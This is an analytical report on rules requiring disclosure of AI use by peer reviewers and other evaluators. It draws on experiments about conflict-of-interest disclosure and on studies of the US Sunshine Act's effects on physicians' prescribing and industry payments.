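# Disclosure rules for AI involvement in evaluation and gatekeeping

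## What the rules ask and how disclosure is meant to work

An evaluator is a person or body whose judgment helps decide an outcome for someone else, such as a journal's peer reviewer, an editor, a member of a grant panel or a recruiter. Over the past few years, journals, conferences, research funders and some lawmakers have written rules on whether evaluators may use AI, particularly large language models (LLMs), the systems that chatbots use to read and write text. Many of these are disclosure rules, which require someone to reveal a fact to a named audience. Medicine and science have long had disclosure rules that require doctors and researchers to declare conflicts of interest, the financial or personal ties that could bias a professional judgment.

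In May 2025 a journal rejected a paper by Seongjin Hong, an environmental chemist in South Korea. Hong recounts in *My paper was probably reviewed by AI* (2025) that the first round of reviews was reasonable and the authors answered it, but one reviewer's second report raised new objections. The paper tested a method of chemical analysis in the field, and the reviewer faulted it for not examining how animals feed and mate. The reviewer acknowledged that the authors had replied to the questions but declined to recommend the paper. Hong had an LLM write a sample review, found it strikingly similar to the reviewer's report, and took the comparison to the editor-in-chief. The editor thought it "highly unlikely" that the reviewer had used AI and suggested resubmitting the paper as a new manuscript.

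Hong may well have been right, but the evidence was inconclusive. Several readers of the article pointed out that tired people write generic reviews, as LLMs do. Timothy Hugh Barker, who works on evidence for health policy, described a similar experience in Startup Daily's *What I noticed raised my concerns*. The reviewer had commented on subheadings and a discussion section that Barker's manuscript did not contain, and three chatbots produced comments much like the reviewer's. Barker's editor-in-chief called the findings "concerning and revealing". Hong and Barker brought much the same kind of evidence to their editors and got opposite answers, and Barker concedes that it fell short of proof. In a survey for IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025*, 42% of researchers thought they could accurately detect an AI-written report.

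### Four types of rule

The simplest rule is a ban. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest in its field, banned some reviewers from using LLMs and allowed others limited use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reproduces both policies. The ban covered every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use of LLMs built into tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. Under the limited permission, reviewers could use an LLM to understand the paper and polish their own prose, but could not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or questions for the authors. Neither policy is worded as a disclosure rule, but a reviewer who accepts the terms and submits a review in effect declares that the review follows them, and that declaration can be false.

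Other organisers allow AI if the evaluator declares it. PREreview, a platform where researchers post reviews of papers that no journal has yet accepted, expects people to write the reviews and to declare any AI help. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, describes two problems. Staff sometimes find a review that seems to come from an AI although nobody declared it. Other reviewers declare their AI use properly but publish several reviews very quickly. Their declarations satisfy the rule but don't show whether anyone read the papers carefully.

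A declaration to an editor may never reach the author. Under a notice rule, the organisation that runs the evaluation tells the person being judged that AI is involved. AAAI-26, an AI conference, came close to this when it added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. New York City requires employers to notify job candidates before certain automated tools assess them.

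The New York law also contains the remaining type of rule, audit publication. Employers must publish a summary of a bias audit, which compares how often a hiring tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. Because the audit describes the tool's results over many people, candidates can't learn from it why the employer rejected them.

### Two routes to an effect

*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) sets out the standard theory of disclosure for advisers with conflicts of interest, which also applies to evaluators. The audience may discount the advice. A patient who knows that a drug company pays the doctor can give the doctor's recommendation less weight, and an editor who knows that an LLM drafted a review can seek another opinion. The discloser may also show restraint, by turning down the payment or writing the review unaided, because somebody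 will know. In the theory, restraint follows from discounting, since advisers who want people to take their advice have a reason to avoid anything that would make it suspect.

*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman 2014), a review of research on mandatory disclosure, describes how posted hygiene grades in Los Angeles changed where people ate, which gave restaurants a motive to clean up, as the theory predicts. The grades also led some inspectors to distort their scores. But disclosers often show restraint even when their audience does hardly any discounting. Most studies find that calorie labels have little or no effect on what customers order. Yet when researchers compared the menus of five fast-food chains in places that required the labels with those of four chains elsewhere, the chains under the rule had added more healthy main dishes, though the average calorie content of main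 dishes changed similarly in both groups. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman suspect that sellers overestimate how closely the public is watching, or feel guilty. They wonder whether the effect will last once sellers notice that few customers care.

This distinction affects how to judge a rule. If an AI declaration works through restraint, it can succeed even if no editor ever acts on it, and its effect would appear in how reviewers work. If it works through discounting, editors need to understand how the disclosed fact skews the advice. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah expect that people who lack this understanding may simply ignore the disclosure.

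A rise in trust is a success for transparency only if the people or systems that receive the trust deserve it, though people often count it as one regardless. In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of savers who needed to trust less because their financier, Bernard Madoff, stole their money. O'Neill says, "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Disclosure can push trust in the wrong direction, because an audience may take a declared payment as a sign of honesty or professional standing and believe the adviser more.

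Distrust can also be a mistake, because an editor who automatically marks down a declared AI review may be discarding the better of two reports. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better, on every measure they could construct, than reviews by well-paid human experts whose work editors and authors had rated unusually good. They also cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. At one medical journal, human reports on 119 articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT's. At another, editors who did not know which reviews came from AI preferred the AI ones on five of seven criteria.

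### Three questions, and the arithmetic of concealment

Rules this different can be compared by who tells whom, who verifies the declaration, and what sanction follows a false one. Verification here means any test of a declaration against evidence other than the declarer's word. If Hong's journal had required reviewers to declare AI use, the reviewer would have told the editor. The editor could have verified the declaration only by reading the prose, and had already done so without noticing anything wrong.

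The answers to the last two questions combine into a simple condition, familiar from the economics of crime. A rule binds a self-interested person when

*p × S > B*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *S* is the cost of the sanction to that person, and *B* is what concealment saves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an LLM saves a reviewer six hours under a ban, and that the sanction is the loss of the reviewer's own paper, which represents 300 hours of work. Detection then needs to succeed more than 2% of the time. If the sanction is an awkward email that the reviewer would pay one hour to avoid, even certain detection will not do. And no sanction, however heavy, deters anyone who is sure of not being caught.

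False positives, cases wrongly flagged as violations, weaken the deterrent. If the check catches 3% of those who break the ban but also flags 1% of those who comply, breaking the ban adds only two percentage points to the risk of being flagged. Multiplied by 300 hours, that is an expected loss of six hours. The LLM saves the same amount of time, so the check no longer deters violations.

*B* also depends on the type of rule. Under a ban, a reviewer who conceals AI use saves hours of work. Where AI is allowed on condition of disclosure, the reviewer saves those hours either way, and concealment avoids only the effort of declaring and any resulting loss of standing. That should make such a rule much easier to enforce. But the more an editor discounts declared AI reviews, the more a reviewer gains by concealing AI use, so where nobody can check, discounting discourages the declarations it relies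 on. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) raises the possibility that some authors already conceal LLM help with their papers to avoid stigma among readers and editors.

Many people, though, comply because they think it is right. In an experiment in *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let paid advisers choose between a scheme that rewarded them for misleading a client and one that rewarded them only if the client's estimate was accurate. Advisers who refused the misleading scheme earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who took it, and 74% of those who refused gave an ethical reason.

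It is less clear how far conscience will make people follow rules on AI. In the anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran after ICML 2026, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using an LLM anyway. Some of the rest presumably broke the rule but would not admit it, and some who kept it may have done so from fear, since ICML also penalised violators. Kim and colleagues also cite a study of 48,340 respondents in which roughly half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policy, and over half reported hiding their use. A rule that relies on conscience alone also puts scrupulous people at a disadvantage, because they declare their AI use and bear any discount while others pass for unaided.

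### Why AI use is harder to check than a payment

A reviewer's use of a chatbot can be harder to check than a company's payment to a doctor. The payment appears in both parties' accounts with a date and an amount, and the tie it creates may last for years, so an investigator can still find it long afterward. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot does so once, usually alone, and may leave no trace that a journal could access. Each review is also a separate decision, so an honest declaration about one is not evidence about the next.

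Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman distinguish information that can be verified from information that cannot. In their example, a doctor recommends a clinical trial to a patient. A regulator can require the doctor to disclose a referral fee, but a duty to disclose whether the doctor sincerely thinks the trial suitable would be useless, because nobody can check the answer. AI use in reviewing has so far been closer to the doctor's sincerity, in that it is hard to verify unless organisers arrange in advance for it to leave a mark.

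Poon (2026), in *Beyond disclosure*, attributes the difficulty to visibility. Anyone can compare an author's AI declaration with the published paper, whereas a reviewer's declaration usually concerns a report that almost nobody will read. Poon is a director of XSci, a platform that offers AI reviews which authors can make public, and so has an interest in this remedy, publishing reviews. It would let more people look, but having the full text of their reviews was not enough for Hong and Barker.

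A conflict of interest is also easier to interpret than a disclosure of AI use. A payment from a drug's manufacturer suggests which way the bias runs, and the sum gives a rough idea of how strong it might be. "Used AI" may refer to a corrected comma or to a whole review that nobody read through. Even if the AI wrote the whole review, it is hard to say which way to adjust. Critics say LLM reviewers are too lenient, but also that they fail to reward novelty.

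### How many reviewers use AI

The most widely quoted figure for AI use in peer review is 53%, from a survey of 1,645 researchers that Frontiers, a large open-access publisher, ran in May and June 2025. Frontiers announced the result as *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025). According to the whitepaper, *Unlocking AI's untapped potential* (2025), the survey asked how often respondents used AI tools when reviewing, and regular use was limited. *AI in peer review* (2025), a companion article for young researchers, describes the 53% as people who had tried AI in reviewing, mostly to polish or summarise. Only about 19% used it to examine a paper's methods, statistics or reasoning.

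Frontiers' respondents chose to take part, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The company has its own AI review assistant and presented the findings as a case for wider use. Two of its figures are also easy to misread. The 87% adoption among early-career researchers in its announcement refers to AI tools in general; among reviewers with up to five years' experience, the figure was 61%. *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), from the publishing standards body NISO, gives 24% as the share who used AI for reviewing in 2024, but in the whitepaper 24% is the share who had increased their use over the past year.

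In NISO's summary, the figure varies widely by region, from 31% in North America to 46% in Europe and 77% in China. Other surveys found lower rates. IOP Publishing, which does not permit reviewers to write reports with generative AI, found in 2025 that 32% of 348 respondents had used it in reviewing, and it cites 12% from a survey by the publisher Wiley a year earlier. In *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), reviewers reported using LLMs sparingly, most often to improve a review's presentation or make it more polite. Declared use appears to be far lower than any of these figures, at least among authors. Research cited in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found that in early 2025 about 40 journal papers showed statistical signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it.

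## Laboratory experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Researchers have studied the disclosure of conflicts of interest for much longer than declarations of AI use. In a laboratory, they can also pay advisers to reveal what they really believe and compare it with what the advisers tell other people, which no journal can do. In the best-known of these experiments, disclosure left the people who received the advice worse off.

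### The coin jar

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had a better look at it. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the details. The 147 participants were Carnegie Mellon University students. In each of six rounds, the advisers, who knew that the jar held between $10 and $30, examined it closely and wrote down a suggested value. Each estimator then received one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and made a guess. The experimenter shuffled the suggestions every round and everyone stayed anonymous, so no adviser could build a reputation.

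Estimators earned up to $5 for a guess close to the true value and nothing for one more than $5 out. The first of three groups of advisers earned money on the same scale, and estimators could read this in a note on each suggestion. The second group earned more the further the guess lay above the true value, up to $5.50, and the estimators did not know this. The third group had the same incentive to mislead, but it was disclosed to the estimator in large bold type under each suggestion. After each jar, every adviser also wrote down a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The gap between the private estimate and the suggestion measures how far advisers went beyond what they believed.

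| Average per round | Adviser gains from an accurate guess | Adviser gains from a high guess, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
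| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest made suggestions $3.32 above their private estimates when the conflict was not disclosed to the estimator, and $7.10 above when it was. (Cain left out two suggestions, of one cent and $4,000, by one adviser in the disclosed group.) With disclosure, estimators discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but the suggestions were $4 higher. The estimators' errors grew significantly and their earnings fell by about a fifth, while the advisers earned more. Both changes in earnings fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

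The estimators who received a disclosure guessed $18.14 on average, and the jars held $18.16. They still lost money because their individual guesses were far too high or far too low. Using jars of coins also complicated the experiment, because students tend to underestimate the coins' value even when they have no reason to mislead. An inflated suggestion was therefore sometimes accidentally closer to the truth than an honest one, and an estimator who sensibly marked it down could end up further away.

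Cain's follow-up experiment removed this problem. Its 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and just over $200,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, the advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand, and in the last two rounds everyone learned the real price of the previous house. Advisers' private estimates averaged between $200,000 and $204,000 in every group, but those with a conflict suggested $236,138 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Disclosure led estimators to mark the advice down significantly more, yet they earned less, $0.87 a house with disclosure and $1.37 without it.

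### Why advisers exaggerate more

Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. The first is moral licence, in which advisers who have disclosed a conflict feel less guilty about misleading someone they have warned. Some of the best evidence for it comes from a game in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) that was designed mainly to study the people who receive advice. In the first experiment, an adviser in Pittsburgh recommended one of two dice to a stranger. Each die offered six prizes, such as gift cards and chocolate bars, and 98% of people in a pilot test preferred die A. Some advisers had a conflict, because they got a roll of their own only if the stranger chose die B.

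An adviser who won a roll this way could use either die, and chose in private. Of the advisers who had disclosed their conflict, 62% took the better die, compared with 33% of those who had kept it quiet. The others who had kept quiet took the die they had recommended, as if to convince themselves that the advice had been fair. The stranger never saw the choice, so advisers had no strategic reason to pick one die over the other, and relief from guilt is a plausible explanation. But the comparison rests on 50 advisers, and the difference was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers repeated the game with larger prizes.

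Research on moral licence, the idea that people who have behaved well feel free to behave worse afterwards, also gives some reason for caution. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a meta-analysis, links the strength of the effect to whether other people are watching, and its evidence that the effect occurs in private is inconclusive. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment were anonymous, so moral licence would have to work in private to explain their behaviour.

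The second explanation is strategic exaggeration. Advisers who expect the audience to discount their advice inflate it to compensate, which Cain likens to yelling at people who have covered their ears. A selfish adviser may not gain by this, because the audience may ignore an extreme figure from someone with a known motive. But the pay scale in the coin-jar experiment gave advisers a reason to exaggerate, because their pay stopped rising once the estimator's guess was about $5 above the true value. An adviser who expected the estimator to believe the suggestion needed to inflate it by about $5, and one who expected the estimator to take off $3 needed to inflate it by $8. The actual figures, $3.32 and $7.10, fit this pattern reasonably well, but moral licence would also lead advisers to inflate more after disclosure.

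Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sah ran a direct replication of that work in 2019, and disclosure again led to worse advice. As in the original, disclosure had little or no effect on the people advised, who did not guess higher, make larger errors or discount the advice more. The evidence that disclosure can make advisers exaggerate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people they advise.

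### Why the audience doesn't correct for it

People who understand how a conflict of interest skews advice must still disregard the figure the adviser gave them. Cain and Moore tested whether people can do this by asking 112 students questions such as the size of the US population. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from somebody who wanted them to answer too high, some that its source wanted them to answer too low, some that it was random, and some read only a vague warning. The students' answers shifted strongly towards the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

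People sometimes give an adviser's advice more weight after a disclosure. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor play a surgeon who explained two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to a bias towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when the surgeon did not mention it. The men took the admission as a sign of expertise.

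A second opinion helps people correct for an adviser's bias. Cain and colleagues found that people corrected better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side. Robertson likewise found that disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when unbiased advisers were also available. Journal editors can usually make a similar comparison, because they read several reviews of each paper.

People can also discount conflicted advice too much. Robertson's results suggest that disclosure may hurt laypeople when the advice is sound. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, point out that many experiments combined disclosure with poor advice, which makes distrust look justified. They ran six experiments with good advice and describe a "disclosure penalty", a loss of trust in good advisers who declare a conflict.

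### The burden of disclosure

People may follow advice even when they distrust it. In the dice game, the strangers could see every prize before they chose, so they needed no help judging which die was better. When a conflicted adviser recommended the worse die, 53% took it if the adviser did not disclose the conflict and 81% took it if the adviser did, although they trusted the advice less after disclosure. They said they wanted to help the adviser and felt uncomfortable refusing. "I gain if you choose B" sounds like a request for a favour, and Sah, Loewenstein and Cain call this pressure the burden of disclosure. The effect persisted with larger prizes. In a version with a top prize of $50, disclosure raised compliance from 36% to 82%.

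The researchers then varied who disclosed the conflict. When the strangers learned of it from their written instructions, 52% followed the bad advice, compared with 84% when the adviser told them. They trusted the adviser about equally in both cases. In another version, compliance was 47% when the strangers knew that the adviser was unaware of the disclosure, 72% when the adviser was aware of it, and 92% when the adviser had made it in person.

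Privacy also reduced compliance after a disclosure. In front of the adviser, 88% took the worse die, but only 50% kept it once the adviser had left and they could change their minds. Disclosure still raised compliance from 15% to 59% when people chose in private from the start.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, identified another source of pressure, the fear that refusing will look like an accusation. In their field experiment, a man on a ferry offered passengers $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. Sah reports that 8% took the ticket when the man gave no advice, 20% when he recommended it and 42% when he added that he would get a bonus. Part of the increase may be kindness, since the ticket cost the passengers little. The pressure should be weaker in peer review, where an editor usually reads a declaration alone and can reject a review without facing the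 reviewer.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In the experiments described so far, advisers could not choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein gave them that choice, but first ran a version without it. In that version, 97 advisers each helped a client estimate how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The advisers knew the answer was 409, while the client saw only a small corner of the grid. Clients earned $5 for a guess within 10 dots of the truth, and advisers earned $5 if the guess was too high or $10 if it was at least 100 dots too high. Disclosure backfired as before. Advice averaged 29 dots too high without disclosure and 92 with it.

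The second experiment let advisers choose between $10 for a large overestimate and $5 for an accurate guess. When the client would not learn about the choice, 63% chose the $10 conflict of interest, compared with 33% when the client would. The average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 too high with it, and the share of clients who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%. Among advisers who chose the conflict, those who had to disclose it did not give significantly worse advice than those who did not. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people who have chosen a conflict find it harder to feel innocent.

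A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, produced the same pattern. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 16% with disclosure. In another group, advisers could choose whether to disclose, and their clients learned if they had chosen not to. In that group, 23% accepted the conflict, and everyone who refused it disclosed that they had.

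Sah and Loewenstein did not randomly assign people between the first two experiments, which also differed slightly in the number of dots and the pay, so the comparison between them is weaker than the comparisons within each. The later experiments have proper control groups, though, and the two agree. A more important limit is that nobody could lie about the conflict. An adviser in the third experiment could stay silent, but could not take the $10 option and declare no conflict. In this report's terms, the experimenters had already verified every declaration.

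### Are the favourable experiments realistic?

Disclosure has also worked better where biased advice could hurt advisers in other ways. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review three such results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when the audience got feedback and advisers could build a reputation, and Church and Kuang found that it did when the audience could punish bad advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers of the norms of their setting, so it reduces bias where the norm is to put clients first and increases bias where the norm is self-interest.

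Cain and Banker object that these experiments made it unrealistically clear when an adviser was lying. Koch and Schmidt told their advisers a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave advice outside it. Feedback then exposed the lie before the next round. In the earlier experiments the range was wide, so a bad suggestion could pass as an honest mistake. Cain and Banker think real medicine is closer to this, since many doctors with ties to opioid makers could plausibly have believed the drugs were right for their patients. Cain and Banker raise a similar problem with some of Sah's experiments, where the medical advisers knew that one option was clearly better and the financial advisers did not.

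In the house-price experiment, disclosure cost estimators money even though they kept the same adviser and learned the real prices. Two rounds of feedback may have been too few to prevent this. Deck and Tracy (2021) found in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that client ratings restrained advisers in a coin-jar experiment only when the conflict was not disclosed.

Disclosure can fail even when biased advice is plainly false. In Sah and Loewenstein's first experiment, the advisers knew the exact number of dots and the clients knew this, but disclosure still made the advice worse. However, those clients never learned the right answer during the game, so no adviser risked being caught. The favourable results more likely arose because lies came to light and had consequences.

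The objection also applies to Cain's own experiments, so neither set measures unconscious bias well. The coin-jar experiment is weak evidence about doctors who are biased without realising it, because its advisers wrote down one value in private and suggested a much higher one. Their private estimates were slightly higher when they had a conflict, which may reflect some sincere bias, but the difference was not significant.

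Cain and Banker do not discuss the experiments in which advisers could refuse the conflict. Their argument does not undermine those results, because an adviser who turns down a payment removes its unconscious influence along with any temptation to lie. The more serious doubt is whether the results hold at higher stakes, since refusing a gamble on $10 is easier than refusing a consulting contract. Sah and Loewenstein reply that a larger payment is also more embarrassing to disclose, so the deterrent grows with the temptation, but their experiments did not vary the amount.

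McCartney's (2025) UK briefing, *Conflicts of interest in healthcare*, lists moral licence, strategic exaggeration and the fear of signalling mistrust among the unintended effects of declarations, but does not mention the finding that a duty to disclose can lead people to avoid conflicts.

The best predictor of whether disclosure helps or harms is whether the discloser can still avoid the thing disclosed. The coin-jar advisers could not change how they were paid, so disclosure could affect only their advice, and it made the advice worse. A surgeon who admits to a bias towards surgery is in the same position. Sah notes that timing also matters, because advisers who learn of the duty to disclose only after accepting a payment can no longer refuse it. Reviewers who know before they start that they must declare LLM use can still choose, for each manuscript, not to use one.

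## The public register of industry payments to American physicians

Experiments in which advisers could turn down a conflict of interest suggest that a duty to disclose might lead some doctors to refuse drug companies' money. In the United States, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they give to physicians and teaching hospitals, from research grants and consulting fees to lunches. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, publishes the reports in a searchable online register called Open Payments. Companies began recording payments for it in August 2013, and the first data went online at the end of September 2014.

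Companies, not physicians, report the payments, and physicians can review the entries about them and dispute any that are wrong. For 2026, CMS's *Data Collection* page sets the reporting threshold at $13.82 for a single payment, or $138.13 for the total of a year's smaller payments from one company. Torgerson, Wayant and colleagues (2022), in *Ten years later*, defend this arrangement against critics who think the data are incomplete. They point out that a company must report a payment whether or not the physician considers it a conflict, and that audits and comparison with other sources improve the data. Researchers also use the register to check what authors declare in medical journals.

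The Act fines companies $1,000 to $10,000 for each payment they fail to report, and $10,000 to $100,000 if the failure is deliberate, with yearly caps of $150,000 and $1 million, adjusted for inflation. In 2020 the device maker Medtronic paid $1.11 million to settle allegations that it had not properly reported payments to a neurosurgeon. These sums are small for a large company, but companies also gain little by hiding payments, since most are legal.

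### What happened to prescribing

Researchers usually estimate the effect of a disclosure law by comparing the change in places that came under the law with the change over the same period in places that did not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that the two groups share. The estimate is wrong if something else affected only one group.

Several states had disclosure laws before the national one, and the earliest evidence on them was discouraging. Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2012) studied how laws in Maine and West Virginia affected prescriptions for statins, which lower cholesterol, and for a common type of antidepressant, using neighbouring states for comparison. Lexchin (2026) reports in *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* that doctors hardly switched from brand-name drugs to generics, and that the small change was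 not statistically significant. But Maine and West Virginia kept the companies' reports confidential, so patients and colleagues could not look a doctor up.

Massachusetts's disclosure law took effect in mid-2009, and the state published the payments on a searchable website in November 2010. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2020), in *Let the Sunshine In*, used an insurer's records to compare doctors in the state's border counties with doctors just across the border in Connecticut, New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island. Prescriptions fell for all three types of drug they studied: statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics.

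It is much less clear how far prescriptions fell. *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (Medical Xpress, 2020) reports a drop of 46–54% for brand-name statins, 50–56% for brand-name antidepressants and 31–32% for brand-name antipsychotics. But *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) cites the same work for a fall of 11% in brand-name statins. The results for generics are also puzzling, because their makers usually pay doctors nothing. An early version of the study, reported in *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (Guest, 2017), found that generic statins fell by 38–46%. The 2020 summary also has generics declining, though less than brand-name drugs. Guo and colleagues suggest that doctors started to watch themselves and prescribed less of everything. A drop of that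 size in drugs that nobody was promoting could also mean that something else changed in Massachusetts, such as the number of patients the insurer covered there.

A second study of the same law suggests a smaller effect in the same direction. Chao and Larkin (2022), in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure*, followed 5,730 physicians in Massachusetts and four other states over 48 months and found that Massachusetts doctors cut their prescriptions of brand-name drugs. Li and colleagues put the reduction at 6.4%, while UCLA Anderson Review's summary, *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, puts it at about 4%. According to the summary, the decline came mostly from doctors who took little or no money after the law, and those who took the most did not change significantly. The summary's headline calls the unaffected doctors "high-prescribing", which is misleading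 because the published paper found that the decline was driven by doctors who had prescribed the most brand-name drugs before the law.

The doctors who kept taking large sums are the closest match in these studies to the coin-jar advisers, who could not avoid their conflict of interest. Moral licence would predict that disclosure made these doctors prescribe more of the promoted drugs, but there is no sign that it did. Doctors sorted themselves into these groups after the law took effect, however, so comparing the groups gives weaker evidence than comparing states.

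Chao and Larkin's results count against the drug companies' argument that meals and fees matter only because they come with information about new medicines. If that were right, doctors who avoided sales representatives should have cut back most on the newest drugs, which they knew least about, but drugs on the market for a year or less were less affected than older ones. A more serious objection to both Massachusetts studies is that the law also restricted some gifts and meals, so part of the fall in prescribing may be the effect of a partial ban rather than disclosure.

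The national law came without such restrictions, which makes it a cleaner test. Li and colleagues reversed the earlier design, using doctors in Massachusetts and Vermont, which already published payments, as the comparison group. They compared them with doctors in neighbouring counties of New York, Rhode Island and New Hampshire, who were facing mandatory public disclosure for the first time. The study covered 1,249 physicians from 2011 to 2015 and counted only new prescriptions. After companies began recording payments in August 2013, prescriptions for brand-name statins fell by 7.3% relative to the comparison group, with no significant change in generic ones. The third of doctors with the highest drug spending before the law cut their brand-name statin prescriptions by about 15%, while the others hardly changed.

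The two groups of doctors started out quite different. Those in the newly covered counties wrote about 0.4 new prescriptions a month for brand-name statins, four times as many as the comparison doctors, so they had more room to cut back for any reason. Li and colleagues left out three brands that lost their patents during the study, and the two groups' prescribing moved roughly in parallel in 2011, but eleven months is a short period to check that. They also can't rule out that some patients who needed a statin went without one.

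In 2021 the Sunshine Act began to cover nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other clinicians, which gave researchers another natural experiment. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, compared these clinicians with physicians, who were already covered, using the Medicare prescriptions of 1.25 million people between 2016 and 2022. The generic share of prescriptions rose by 0.23 percentage points more among the newly covered clinicians, a difference that Nadeem and colleagues consider too small to matter clinically. I would not rely on this result even to show whether the expansion raised or lowered generic prescribing.

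Before adjustment, physicians' generic share rose slightly more than the other clinicians' (2.6 points against 2.3), and the estimate turns positive only after adjustments, chiefly for the two groups' different trends. Disclosure also had less room to change prescribing, because generics already made up about 85% of prescriptions and the newly covered clinicians who took industry money received about $500 a year on average, compared with $2,700 for physicians.

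Lexchin writes that there is no evidence that Open Payments has affected prescribing. Li and colleagues did find such evidence, but they studied only one class of drug in five states.

### What happened to the payments

If doctors prescribe differently because they have stopped taking money, the payments should have changed. This is hard to test because there is usually no record of payments from before a disclosure law. *Mandatory Disclosure* (Chen, Levonyan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using nationwide data that twelve drug companies had released, mostly because of legal settlements. The data covered $316 million in payments to 316,622 physicians between 2009 and 2011.

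Chen and colleagues compared states where the public could see industry payments to doctors, states where companies reported payments only to the government, and states with no reporting law. In the first group (Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont), doctors who took less than $100 received less than similar doctors elsewhere, and doctors who took more than $100 received more. Payments for meals and speaking were lower, and payments for consulting were higher. Payments in states with government-only reporting looked the same as in states with no law. Companies had to do the paperwork in both kinds of reporting state, so Chen and colleagues conclude that publicity made doctors less willing to accept small payments.

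They explain the larger payments by arguing that doctors who dislike publicity cost more to hire, so companies pay the higher price for the doctors most useful to them and drop the rest. However, the states that chose to require publicity may have differed from other states in other ways. Evidence from within Massachusetts reduces this concern, since payments there also became fewer and larger on average when the state's data went online.

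Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2021), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, looked for a similar change when the national register went online. They followed $100 million in payments from 16 diabetes drug brands to 50,000 physicians over 29 months, and compared states that were new to disclosure with states that already had it. On average, monthly payments did not change significantly, but they may have risen for more expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed more heavily. The working-paper version adds that these heavy prescribers continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees. The study measures only the effect of publication, so it would not count a doctor who began refusing lunches a year earlier, when companies started to record them.

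*Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) compared meal and travel payments from four large drug companies before and after the law took effect. It covered 2012 to 2019 and used Massachusetts and Minnesota as comparison states. In the average neighbouring state, the number of doctors accepting meals fell by almost 900 a year relative to either comparison state. Spending on meals also fell, although the difference from Massachusetts was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and travel payments showed no significant change. Each estimate rests on only 16 yearly totals, and the figures for 2012 and 2013 come from a different database from the later ones.

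A comparison of surgeons gives more mixed results. Since a legal settlement in 2007, makers of hip and knee implants had been disclosing their payments, most of which went to orthopaedic surgeons. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* (Rhee, Stanic and Ross, 2020) therefore compares surgeons in other fields with orthopaedic surgeons. Between 2014 and 2017, payments to the other surgeons became 9% more frequent and 8.9% smaller relative to payments to orthopaedic surgeons. But companies were already reporting by 2014, so the study has no baseline from before reporting began and could have missed any early response.

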